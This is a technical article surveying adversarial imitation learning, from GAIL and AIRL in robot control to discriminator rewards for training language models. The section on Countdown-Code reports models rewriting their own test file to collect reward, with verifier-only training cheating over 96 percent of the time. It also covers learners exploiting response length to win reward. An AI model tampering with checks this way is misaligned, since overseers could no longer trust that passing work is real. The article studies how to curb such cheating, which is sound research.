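Behavioral cloning trains the learner only on states and actions from the demonstrations. With a discriminator reward, the learner acts on its own, and a classifier scores how closely each action resembles the expert's. Reinforcement learning then trains the learner to raise that score. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known version of this method.

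### The GAIL loop

GAIL starts with expert trajectories, an untrained policy and a classifier $D(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon's own $D$ is the probability that it came from the learner, but many later papers reverse this.) Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its states and actions.
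2. Update the classifier to score the expert's pairs higher and the learner's pairs lower.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$, which is large when the pair looks like the expert's.
4. Take a policy-gradient step on these rewards, with a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies so that a noisy estimate can't change the policy too much.

The reward keeps changing because the classifier has to learn new differences between the learner and the expert as the learner improves. Generative adversarial networks, which produce images, also train a generator against a classifier. An image generator can be trained directly with the classifier's gradient, whereas GAIL turns the classifier's output into a reward and uses ordinary reinforcement learning.

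Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on it. Many earlier methods were slow because they reran reinforcement learning each time they adjusted the reward. Ho and Ermon proved that if nothing restricts the reward function, the final policy produces state-action pairs with exactly the expert's distribution. With only a few demonstrations, exact matching would be a mistake, because the learner would have to avoid every pair the demonstrations happened to omit. A classifier that treats similar pairs alike gives a looser match.

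### What the classifier measures

Let $p_E(s,a)$ and $p_\theta(s,a)$ be how often the expert and the learner produce each state-action pair. The classifier maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

A single pair contributes $p_E\log D + p_\theta\log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $p_E/D = p_\theta/(1-D)$, so the optimal classifier is

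$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{p_E(s,a)}{p_E(s,a)+p_\theta(s,a)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*}=\log\frac{p_E}{p_\theta}.$$

The classifier gives a score of 0.5 to a pair that the expert and the learner produce equally often. It therefore estimates the ratio between the two distributions using only samples, which is useful when the expert is a person or a closed model whose probabilities are unavailable.

The table shows three formulas that researchers use to turn $D$ into a reward, their values at different levels of $D$, and the divergence that each one minimises when the classifier is optimal. The mixture $m$ is half expert and half learner.

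| Reward | $D=0.01$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.99$ | Divergence minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$, used in GAIL | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 | Jensen–Shannon |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$, used in AIRL | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 | $D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_E)$ |
| $\log D$ | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 | $D_{\text{KL}}(m\,\|\,p_E)$ |

For the AIRL formula, the reward equals $\log(p_E/p_\theta)$, and its average over the learner's pairs is minus the reverse KL. For GAIL, putting $D^*$ into the classifier's objective gives $2D_{\text{JS}}-\log 4$, where

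$$D_{\text{JS}}=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p_E\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,m),$$

and the learner tries to lower this value. The reward $\log D$ is the AIRL reward minus the GAIL reward, and the corresponding difference between divergences simplifies to $2D_{\text{KL}}(m\,\|\,p_E)$. As Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) note in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, such results assume that all episodes have the same length. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a general objective that produces GAIL, AIRL and other methods from different choices of divergence.

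The choice of divergence matters when the expert behaves in more than one way. If a driver sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a learner that can represent only one manoeuvre may average the two and hit the obstacle. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke et al., 2019) argues that behavioural cloning and GAIL often average the expert's behaviours, while minimising reverse KL leads the learner to choose one side.

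In the example with two correct methods, the expert always writes A and the learner writes it once in a hundred attempts. If each response counts as a single action, the optimal classifier gives

$$D^*(\text{A})=\frac{1}{1+0.01}\approx 0.99, \qquad D^*(\text{B})=D^*(\text{wrong})=0.$$

The GAIL reward is 4.6 for A and zero for everything else, so B gets the same reward as a wrong answer. If the learner writes A 1 percent of the time, a group of eight responses has a $0.99^8$, or 92 percent, chance of containing no A. All eight rewards are then zero, and GRPO learns nothing from the group. If the learner wrote A once in a million attempts, only about one group in 125,000 would contain it.

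A real classifier generalises, so a wrong solution that begins like A may score higher than one that doesn't. This could guide the learner towards A before it has written A in full, but it also rewards solutions that merely look like the expert's.

### Recovering a reusable reward

If GAIL succeeds completely, the learner and expert become indistinguishable and the classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere. Every action then earns the same reward, so the final classifier can't train another learner. Fu, Luo and Levine addressed this with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They build the learner's own action probability into the classifier:

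$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}.$$

Only $f$ has to be learned. When the learner matches the expert, $D=0.5$, which implies $f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, so $f$ still contains information after training. But it only describes how likely the expert was to take each action, which may be a poor guide if the environment changes.

Many different rewards are consistent with the same demonstrations. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, doesn't change the best policy. Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, except at its ends. A reward for reaching the exit of a maze can therefore produce the same behaviour as a reward for each step along the expert's route, but the two lead to different behaviour once somebody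 moves a wall.

AIRL tries to separate the goal from the route by writing

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and a chain of linked states connects every state to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Text generation doesn't meet the third condition, because each prefix has only one predecessor and is therefore linked only to prefixes that differ from it in the last token.

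In the AIRL paper's maze experiment, the wall moved between training and testing, and only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In another experiment, the methods learned from a four-legged robot running forwards, and two of its legs were then shrunk and disabled. On the altered robot, a new policy trained on the AIRL reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact robot scored −59, and policies retrained on rewards from an earlier adversarial method scored about −44.

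When the environment stayed the same, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well. The state-only restriction could lower AIRL's performance. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 892 with the restriction and 1,840 without it.

### Why the learner's own states change the bound

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explains how discriminator methods differ from cloning over long horizons. A moment is the average of some function of states and actions over a policy's trajectories, such as a car's average speed or the share of time it spends off the road. If the learner matches the expert on a set of moments that includes the unknown true reward, both earn the same total reward on average. Imitation then becomes a game in which a discriminator looks for the function whose average differs most between the learner and the expert.

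Swamy and colleagues classify methods by what they match and where they match it. In the table, $\epsilon$ is the average mismatch left after training, and $u$ is the recoverability parameter from DAgger's bound.

| What the learner matches | What training requires | Order of the worst loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards at each step, on the learner's trajectories | Access to the environment | $\epsilon H$ | GAIL |
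| Long-run values of actions, on the expert's states | Demonstrations only | $\epsilon H^2$ | Cloning |
| Long-run values of actions, on the learner's states | The environment and an expert who answers queries | $\epsilon uH$ | DAgger |

In the earlier trap example, a learner with an average error of 0.001 on the expert's states over 100 steps falls into the trap in one run out of ten, and so loses about 10 of 100 points on average. On its own trajectories, it spends about 10 percent of all steps in a trap the expert never enters, so the average mismatch is about 0.1. Both bounds give the same loss:

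$$0.001\times 100^2 = 0.1\times 100 = 10.$$

A discriminator applied to the learner's trajectories can penalise every step the learner spends in the trap, whereas cloning counts only a single wrong action. A given $\epsilon$ is therefore a stronger guarantee when measured on the learner's trajectories, but it can also be harder to achieve. In the example, the learner must fall into the trap only once in a thousand runs to reduce its mismatch to 0.001. Swamy and colleagues prove that when mistakes are irreversible, keeping the loss linear in $H$ may require the rate of wrong actions to fall in proportion to $1/H$.

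The search is also harder. In a task with 20 steps and two actions at each, a learner has 40 actions to consider if it is given the expert's state at every step, but about a million trajectories if it has to choose the whole path itself. Matching rewards can require searching all of them.

The comparison with cloning also takes $\epsilon$ as given. The later bound for cloning from Foster and colleagues has no explicit dependence on the horizon when the learner can represent the expert and uses the logarithmic loss, so a long task doesn't by itself favour a discriminator.

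### How a learned reward could beat cloning

The classifier learns from the same demonstrations that cloning would use, so it isn't obvious how its reward could give the learner more information than cloning does. In control, part of the extra information comes from the environment, because the learner acts and observes where its actions lead, including in states the expert never visited. This explanation is weaker for text, where the effect of choosing a token is already known (it is added to the prefix) and the model usually can't delete a token to undo a mistake.

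*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) examines a closely related puzzle about learning from human preferences between pairs of responses. A developer can train a policy directly on the pairs, or fit a reward model to them and then use reinforcement learning. Fitting a reward model can lose information about the preferences, and neither that step nor sampling from the learner can add any.

In theory, learning a reward model and then optimising a policy against it need not improve on training the policy directly. Suppose reward models and policies are equally expressive, so that every reward is the log-probability some policy gives to a response, $r(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs, produces a policy proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. Since $e^{\log\pi(y\mid x)}=\pi(y\mid x)$, reinforcement learning with perfect optimisation returns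 the policy that direct training would have found.

In practice, the two-stage method did better than direct training. The experiment trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, using the same starting model, preference data and loss for both methods. The loss was DPO (direct preference optimisation), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. In the two-stage method, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model of the same size ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o, as judge, chose the resulting summaries over human ones 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 49.7 percent after direct training. A second pass of direct training raised that 49.7 percent to 52.2 percent. A round of the two-stage method after direct training raised it to 59.3 percent without new human data.

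The paper's preferred explanation is that a reward can be simpler than the policy that maximises it. In a maze, the reward only has to mark the exit, while the policy has to specify the correct turn at every junction. Neural networks seem to need less data to learn simpler functions. If so, fitting a reward first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas training a policy directly searches among all policies.

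The paper tests this on tasks where judging a summary should be about as hard as writing one, and the gain almost disappeared. When the model wrote two-word summaries, the win rate was 21.9 percent after direct training and 23.2 percent after the two-stage method. When the preferences came from word overlap with a hidden human summary, the overlap scores were 0.354 and 0.352. Both results fit the explanation, but both could have other causes. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement, and a reward model may be unable to predict the wording of a summary it can't see.

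All these experiments used preferences. The paper suggests that the reasoning extends to demonstrations but doesn't test this. The equivalence proof also doesn't directly cover GAIL, because GAIL's classifier depends on the current learner as well as the expert. The explanation is still plausible for discriminator rewards, particularly where expert behaviour is easier to recognise than to produce.

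### Rewards for lasting too long or stopping too soon

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the sign of the reward can matter more than what the classifier has learned. Rewards stop when an episode ends, which is equivalent to a reward of zero from then on. The GAIL reward is never negative, so an agent usually collects more reward by staying in the episode than by finishing it.

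Their example has a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. Suppose the learner goes back to the start once before finishing, so it makes four moves: start to middle, middle to start, start to middle and middle to goal. The move from start to middle accounts for half of both the expert's and the learner's moves, so $D=0.5$. The move to the goal accounts for half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the learner's, so $D=2/3$. The expert never goes back, so that move has $D=0$. The GAIL rewards are

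$$r(\text{start}\to\text{middle})=\log 2\approx 0.69, \quad r(\text{middle}\to\text{goal})=\log 3\approx 1.10, \quad r(\text{middle}\to\text{start})=0.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are

$$\text{direct: } 0.69+0.99(1.10)\approx 1.78, \qquad \text{with one loop: } 0.69+0+0.99^2(0.69)+0.99^3(1.10)\approx 2.44.$$

The learner earns more reward by going in a circle. Retraining the classifier doesn't fix this, because half of the learner's moves go from start to middle no matter how many loops it makes. That move keeps its reward of 0.69, so another loop nearly always increases the total reward.

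The reward $\log D$ has the opposite fault. It is never positive, so each extra step lowers the return. Ignoring discounting, a walking robot that imitates its expert perfectly for 1,000 steps, with $D=0.5$ throughout, gets a return of $1{,}000\times(-0.69)=-690$. A robot that imitates poorly for ten steps, with $D=0.01$, and then falls over gets a higher return of $10\times(-4.61)=-46$. The AIRL reward can take either sign, but early in training the classifier easily recognises the learner's actions, so most rewards are negative. The learner may then end episodes early instead of learning to imitate.

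To measure the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier with one that always output 0.5, so every step on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earned a reward of 0.69. Without using any demonstrations, the learner still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioral cloning, because staying upright earned more reward and is most of what Hopper requires. On robot-arm tasks where the aim was to finish quickly, the GAIL reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

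One remedy is to extend every trajectory past its end with an artificial absorbing state that leads only to itself. The classifier learns a reward for this state as it does for any other. If the expert finishes quickly, the absorbing state resembles expert behavior and the agent earns a reward at each later step, so it no longer gains by delaying. If the expert stays upright throughout, the absorbing state does not resemble expert behavior, so the agent earns little by ending early.

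### When the classifier wins too easily

A discriminator reward also becomes uninformative when the learner and expert barely overlap. Suppose the classifier gives one of the learner's attempts $D=0.001$ and a better one $D=0.002$. Their GAIL rewards are about 0.001 and 0.002, so the improvement barely raises the reward. This is called saturation. The Jensen–Shannon divergence equals its maximum, $\log 2$, for any two non-overlapping distributions, whether they are close together or far apart. GRPO would magnify the small reward differences by dividing by their standard deviation, but this would also magnify the classifier's errors.

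The AIRL rewards for the same attempts are −6.9 and −6.2, so the better attempt still gets a higher reward. However, this reward has no lower limit. With a perfect classifier, a single action that the expert never takes would get a reward of minus infinity.

A classifier can also tell the agent from the expert when their important behaviour already matches, either by memorising a small set of demonstrations or by relying on an incidental habit, such as a human operator's pauses. Most remedies therefore weaken the classifier. A gradient penalty discourages outputs that change steeply with the input, and spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can amplify differences. Developers can also use a smaller network, a lower learning rate, or general methods to reduce overfitting, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

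Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalisation was the best regulariser for the discriminator overall, but dropout and weight decay, which keeps the weights small, were only slightly worse. On the four easiest tasks, the discriminator needed little or no regularisation. With regularisers that didn't act inside the network, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than for the policy.

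Another remedy is to start from a policy trained by behavioral cloning, which is already closer to the expert. Ho and Ermon expected this to speed up GAIL considerably. Orsini and colleagues found little overall benefit, because the policy often got worse as soon as adversarial training began. In *OLLIE*, Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the discriminator, which starts with random weights and so gives a well-trained policy meaningless rewards. When they first trained the discriminator on more than 100 trajectories from the starting policy, the policy kept what it had learned. Their method avoids those extra runs by obtaining a suitable discriminator from the demonstrations and other stored data, and it often reached the expert's level within ten episodes of further training. The earlier disappointing results therefore seem to be due more to a badly matched discriminator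 than to starting from cloning.

### Evidence from control experiments

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on simulated control tasks while varying the number of demonstrations. The table shows some of their average scores, where higher is better.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
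| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL's advantage was largest with few demonstrations and shrank as cloning received more data. On Reacher, where a short robot arm moves to a target, cloning did better than GAIL with 4 or 18 demonstrations and about as well with 11.

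The Hopper and Humanoid results are probably due in part to the survival bias, since in both tasks an episode ends when the robot falls. The bias can't explain the HalfCheetah result, because HalfCheetah episodes have a fixed length. The comparison was also deliberately hard for cloning. Ho and Ermon kept only a sample of the steps, which left about 50 state-action pairs per demonstration, and Kostrikov and colleagues note that cloning is competitive when it receives full trajectories. Spencer and colleagues likewise found many of these benchmarks too easy to show a difference between cloning and more elaborate methods.

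GAIL also needed 25 million steps in the environment for HalfCheetah and 75 million for Humanoid, while cloning needed none. Kostrikov and colleagues reduced the number of steps about tenfold by reusing transitions from earlier versions of the learner. Their classifier therefore compared the expert with a mixture of past learners instead of the current one. The method worked well even without importance ratios to correct this mismatch.

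The largest comparison is by Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices. They usually gave the learner 11 demonstrations, keeping only every twentieth step of each. Their results support the concern about survival bias. Without an absorbing state, the GAIL reward did much better than the alternatives on five tasks where longer episodes tended to mean better behaviour, but this advantage disappeared once they added an absorbing state. Adding expert transitions directly to the policy's training data helped very little, and on Humanoid even one expert transition for every 256 of the learner's own hurt performance. They suspect the classifier had overfitted to the demonstrations and gave those transitions too much reward.

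The AIRL reward performed best with demonstrations from a trained policy, but the GAIL reward performed best with human demonstrations of opening a door and hammering a nail. The people could stop when they considered the task finished, whereas the learner always had to act for exactly 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. Orsini and colleagues suggest that the GAIL reward works better in this case because the Jensen–Shannon divergence puts a finite penalty on each unavoidable difference. On these tasks, the learner also did better when the classifier was given only states, without actions. Two tasks are too few for a general rule about human experts, but they show that rankings based on demonstrations from trained policies can change when the expert is a person.

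## Discriminator rewards for language models

A discriminator can nearly always distinguish the expert's text from the learner's easily, because two models that answer the same question differ in length, layout and phrasing, whether or not either answer is right. A reward based on those differences can train the learner to copy the expert's style without gaining its skill. The systems that apply discriminator rewards to language models therefore differ mainly in the discriminator's input and in what it is trained to predict.

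### Learning from an expert's text alone

Many commercial models return only text, which rules out distillation methods that need the expert's probability for each token. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, developed generative adversarial distillation (GAD) for this situation. The discriminator starts as a copy of the learner with an extra output, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $s(x,y)$. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, $y_E$ from the expert and $y_\theta$ from the learner, with the loss

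$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_E)-s(x,y_\theta)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The learner's reward is the score of its own response, and GRPO compares eight responses per prompt. The ideal score is the AIRL reward plus a constant for each prompt, and GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group average.

The expert was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which answered about 200,000 prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o graded the learners against its own reference answers, on a scale where 50 means equal quality. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen learner scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after SFT on the expert's answers and 52.1 after GAD. On three other sets of instructions, its average was 49.5 before training, 49.1 after SFT and 51.0 after GAD. The SFT learner shared more short word sequences with the expert than the GAD learner did but got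 lower grades, so it probably copied the expert's phrasing more than the quality of its answers.

These grades call for some caution because the learner outscored its own expert, which got 51.7 on the chatbot prompts. GPT-4o may have favored longer answers, since its instructions listed level of detail among the things to grade. The GAD learner's responses to those prompts averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the expert and 322 for the learner before training. Human readers also preferred GAD to SFT and to the untrained model in most comparisons, but they may like longer answers too.

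The size of the gain also depends on the judge. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with three other models as judges. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen learner, GAD beat SFT by 1.9 points under one judge, 0.5 under another and 0.1 under the third (42.6 against 42.5). For a Llama learner of similar size, the gains ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 points.

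GAD is sensitive to the initial gap between learner and expert. Training normally begins with one pass of SFT on the expert's answers, during which the discriminator is also trained. Without the SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen learner's score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, which Chi and colleagues attribute to the discriminator telling the two models apart too easily. Yue and colleagues had traced a similar failure in control tasks to the same cause. When the learner received SFT but the discriminator started untrained, the score was 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 for SFT alone.

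A discriminator trained only on the learner's latest responses can also forget how to detect earlier faults. If the learner replaces one fault with another, the first disappears from the discriminator's training data, and the learner may later return to it without penalty. Ma and colleagues filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from roughly the previous 16 steps, while the learner still trained only on new responses. This raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points for both learners under all three judges. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy on new responses fell below chance once instead of six times.

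### Multiplying by a verifier reward

In their work on program repair, Damani and colleagues also combined the verifier and discriminator rewards. Their method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), multiplies the two:

$$r(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ passes the check}\,]\cdot D(\phi(y),x).$$

Here $\phi(y)$ is a chosen description of the response, such as the repaired program without the reasoning that preceded it. $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the description came from the expert. A response that fails the check gets zero reward, however human it looks. The discriminator's score matters only for responses that pass, so the discriminator trains only on those.

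Using $D$ itself as the reward keeps every reward between zero and one. With the AIRL formula, a correct repair with $D=0.2$ would earn $\log(0.2/0.8)\approx -1.4$, which is less than the zero that a repair would earn for failing its tests.

With 22,000 human repairs as demonstrations, VARL raised the program repair rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 50 to 65 percent. Training with the verifier reward alone worked about as well, but the resulting model kept rewriting programs from scratch, despite instructions in its prompt not to. The sizes of the VARL model's edits closely followed those of the human repairs.

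Damani and colleagues also applied the method to short stories, which have no automatic check of quality. In place of the verifier, they used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to judge whether the learner's story was better than a human one for the same prompt. In the final evaluation, with GPT-5.5 as the judge instead, the share of the learner's stories preferred to the human ones rose from 2 to 22 percent.

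Training on the judge's verdict alone gave a slightly higher share but made the stories less varied. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of human stories, and about 30 percent were overwritten. Stories from the model trained with VARL stayed much closer to the human mix of tones and styles. Even with the strongest KL penalty tested, which discouraged moving away from the cloned model, the stories were less human-like than with VARL.

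### Demonstrations as a check on a flawed verifier

A verifier reward is only as reliable as its check. Countdown-Code, a version of the Countdown number game, tests what happens when the learner can tamper with that check. The learner receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, with instructions to leave the test unchanged. Training runs whatever version of the test the learner returns, so the learner can get full reward by rewriting the test instead of solving the puzzle. Evaluation uses the original test.

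OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and 10 percent of them contained this kind of cheating. Damani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on them with behavior cloning, then continued with reinforcement learning. With the verifier reward alone, the learner cheated more than 96 percent of the time, at every strength of KL penalty they tried. With VARL, it cheated 1 percent of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent, close to that of a learner trained with the original test. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty failed because it compares models token by token, and a response that cheats can reuse most of the tokens and local patterns of an honest one.

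The discriminator helps because cheating becomes a sign of the learner once the learner does it more often than the expert. Let $h$ be the share of the learner's passing responses that cheat. An ideal discriminator gives cheating and honest solutions the scores

$$D(\text{cheat})=\frac{0.1}{0.1+h}, \qquad D(\text{honest})=\frac{0.9}{0.9+(1-h)}.$$

At $h=0.9$, a cheating response earns 0.1 and an honest solution earns 0.9. Consistent with these rewards, cheating in the experiment rose at around step 30 of VARL training and then quickly fell back to almost nothing.

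The formula also implies that an ideal discriminator would steer the learner towards the demonstrations' own cheating rate of 10 percent, because both scores are 0.5 at $h=0.1$ and cheating scores higher than honesty below that rate. The measured rate of 1 percent is lower, perhaps because the learner rarely sampled a cheating response once the rate had fallen. If most of the demonstrations contained cheating, the learner would presumably learn to cheat.

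When Damani and colleagues added the verifier and discriminator rewards instead of multiplying them, a response that cheated kept the verifier's full point however low its discriminator score, and results on Countdown-Code were much worse. In program repair, the choice made little difference because the learner could get better at making small edits and writing working code at the same time.

### Length, style and other shortcuts

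Length is probably the easiest shortcut to notice. Chi and colleagues trained one learner against a discriminator they had stopped updating. After about 300 steps, the learner was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the expert's average. A discriminator that keeps training soon learns to recognize very long responses as the learner's and stops rewarding them. GAD, which keeps updating its discriminator, showed no such runaway growth over thousands of steps.

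But continued training doesn't stop the discriminator from using length. In the story experiment, Damani and colleagues compared a discriminator that read whole stories with one that read summaries. The whole-story version relied heavily on length, and the learner's stories kept growing and shrinking during training. With summaries, training was steadier and the judge's reward was higher. Gemini wrote each summary, with up to three sentences on each of five topics: plot, characters, coherence, style and originality.

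The summaries hide each story's length, but the prompt also told Gemini to assess how coherent, well structured and original the story was. The same Gemini model supplied the judge's reward, so some of the improvement may come from Gemini's opinions reaching the learner through the summaries as well as the reward. A fairer test of the length shortcut might give the discriminator whole stories cut to equal length.

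The description $\phi$ also determines how far the learner may differ from the expert. In the example with two correct methods, an ideal discriminator that is given the full solution gives B a score of zero, so B earns no reward even though it passes the check. If the discriminator is given only the final answer, it can't distinguish A from B, every passing response gets 0.5, and the reward is equivalent to a plain verifier reward. A useful description keeps the properties worth copying, such as the size of an edit, and leaves out the rest.

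*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) changes the labels instead. Its critic counts the expert's solutions as positive, along with any learner's solution whose final answer agrees with the expert's. The negative examples are the learner's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with deliberately inserted errors. Text in either style can now carry either label, so the critic can't classify a solution just by recognising who wrote it. In the example with two methods, B counts as positive because it reaches the same answer as A.

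The critic estimates the probability that each token belongs to the positive class and converts it to a reward with the AIRL formula. The most reliable version scored only the last token, when the whole solution was visible. The table compares this version with SFT on grade-school maths (GSM8K), general knowledge and science (MMLU-Pro) and medical questions (MedReason). Each cell gives the percentage correct after SFT, then after training with the critic.

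| Learner | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 / 85.8 | 48.1 / 48.5 | 65.4 / 67.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 / 80.6 | 47.2 / 43.3 | 79.5 / 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 / 90.4 | 53.9 / 55.6 | 67.4 / 68.9 |

SFT in this comparison copied the expert's reasoning as well as its answers, so both methods learned from the same material. The critic did better in seven of the nine cases, but outside GSM8K its gains were all under two points and smaller than the margin of error. People wrote the GSM8K demonstrations, and Ren and colleagues found that cloning short human solutions can make a model worse, so the gap on GSM8K may be large partly because SFT harmed the model. Judging every token was much less stable, and Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored only 38.4 percent on GSM8K.

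For questions with a short final answer, agreement with the expert is close to a verifier reward, and the two are identical if the expert is always right. Unlike these checks, the critic can score solutions to new questions whose answers nobody knows. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each test question and kept the one with the highest reward from the critic. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 combinations of learner, dataset and reward spacing, usually by one to six points.

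### A critic that compares answers

Many collections of expert work contain answers without the reasoning behind them. Cloning can teach a model to give such answers directly, but teaching it to reason first is harder, because the probability of an answer $a$ is a sum over every chain of reasoning $z$ that could lead to it:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z,a\mid x).$$

There are far too many reasoning chains to sum over, so Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, let the learner sample its own reasoning and reward only the answer. They prove that if reinforcement learning with a KL penalty fully optimised a learned reward, the expert's answers could be made more likely by raising that reward on the expert's answers and lowering it on the learner's, which is roughly what training a discriminator does.

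Their method, RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation), uses GRPO to train one model in two roles. As the learner, the model reasons and then answers. As the critic, it reads a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the learner, reasons about them, and either picks the one it considers the expert's or declares a tie. On maths problems, the rewards are as follows.

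| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the learner's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

If the two answers are equally good, a critic that guesses earns 0.5 on average, slightly less than it would earn by declaring a tie. The critic should choose an answer only when it is more than 55 percent sure. When it declares a tie, the learner gets 0.6 instead of a random zero or one. If the learner's answer is wrong and the critic picks the right one nine times in ten, the learner earns only 0.1 on average. In one run, the critic settled into declaring a tie about 70 percent of the time.

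Half of the critic's examples come from a replay buffer of the learner's past answers. The stored comparisons that Ma and colleagues later added to GAD serve the same purpose. VARL's discriminator also trains on both old and new responses. In all three systems, only the critic or discriminator trains on old responses, and the learner's updates use new ones.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, DeepMath and poetry writing. In their version of Countdown, the player combines four numbers to make 24, and the demonstrations are GPT-5's solutions. DeepMath contains about 103,000 varied maths problems with known answers. The poetry demonstrations are about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote the matching prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or, for poetry, the percentage of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the human original.

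| Task and learner size | Before | SFT | RARO | Verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

RARO achieved 94 percent of the verifier reward's improvement on Countdown and between 55 and 60 percent on DeepMath. The difference makes sense because checking a Countdown solution takes only a little arithmetic, whereas checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem again.

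RARO's advantage over SFT is weak evidence about distribution mismatch, because the SFT learner gives its answer without reasoning first. On Countdown, SFT scored 40.7 however many tokens it was allowed. RARO scored 33.1 with a limit of 256 tokens, 40.9 with 512 and 61.3 with 4,096, so it beat SFT only when it had enough tokens to search. DeepMath includes worked solutions, but Cai and colleagues removed them for every method. An SFT learner trained on those solutions would have been a more informative comparison.

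Two of the other baselines do reason. In one, the original model wrote an explanation for each expert answer and was then trained on both, scoring 48.6 on DeepMath at 7 billion parameters. In the other, the learner reasoned freely and was rewarded according to how probable the expert's answer became afterwards. It scored 49.3 on DeepMath but only 2.2 on Countdown. At 7 billion parameters, RARO led the better of the two by 8.2 points on DeepMath, compared with 15.2 over SFT.

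The poetry result depends on a single judge, GPT-5, which also wrote the prompts. Training was less stable than in maths. The rewards of both roles fluctuated, though they generally rose.

Removing parts of the method showed how much each one contributed. These tests used the 1.5-billion-parameter learner on DeepMath, where SFT scored 35.7.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 |
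| Separate models for learner and critic | 39.4 |
| No tie option | 38.6 |
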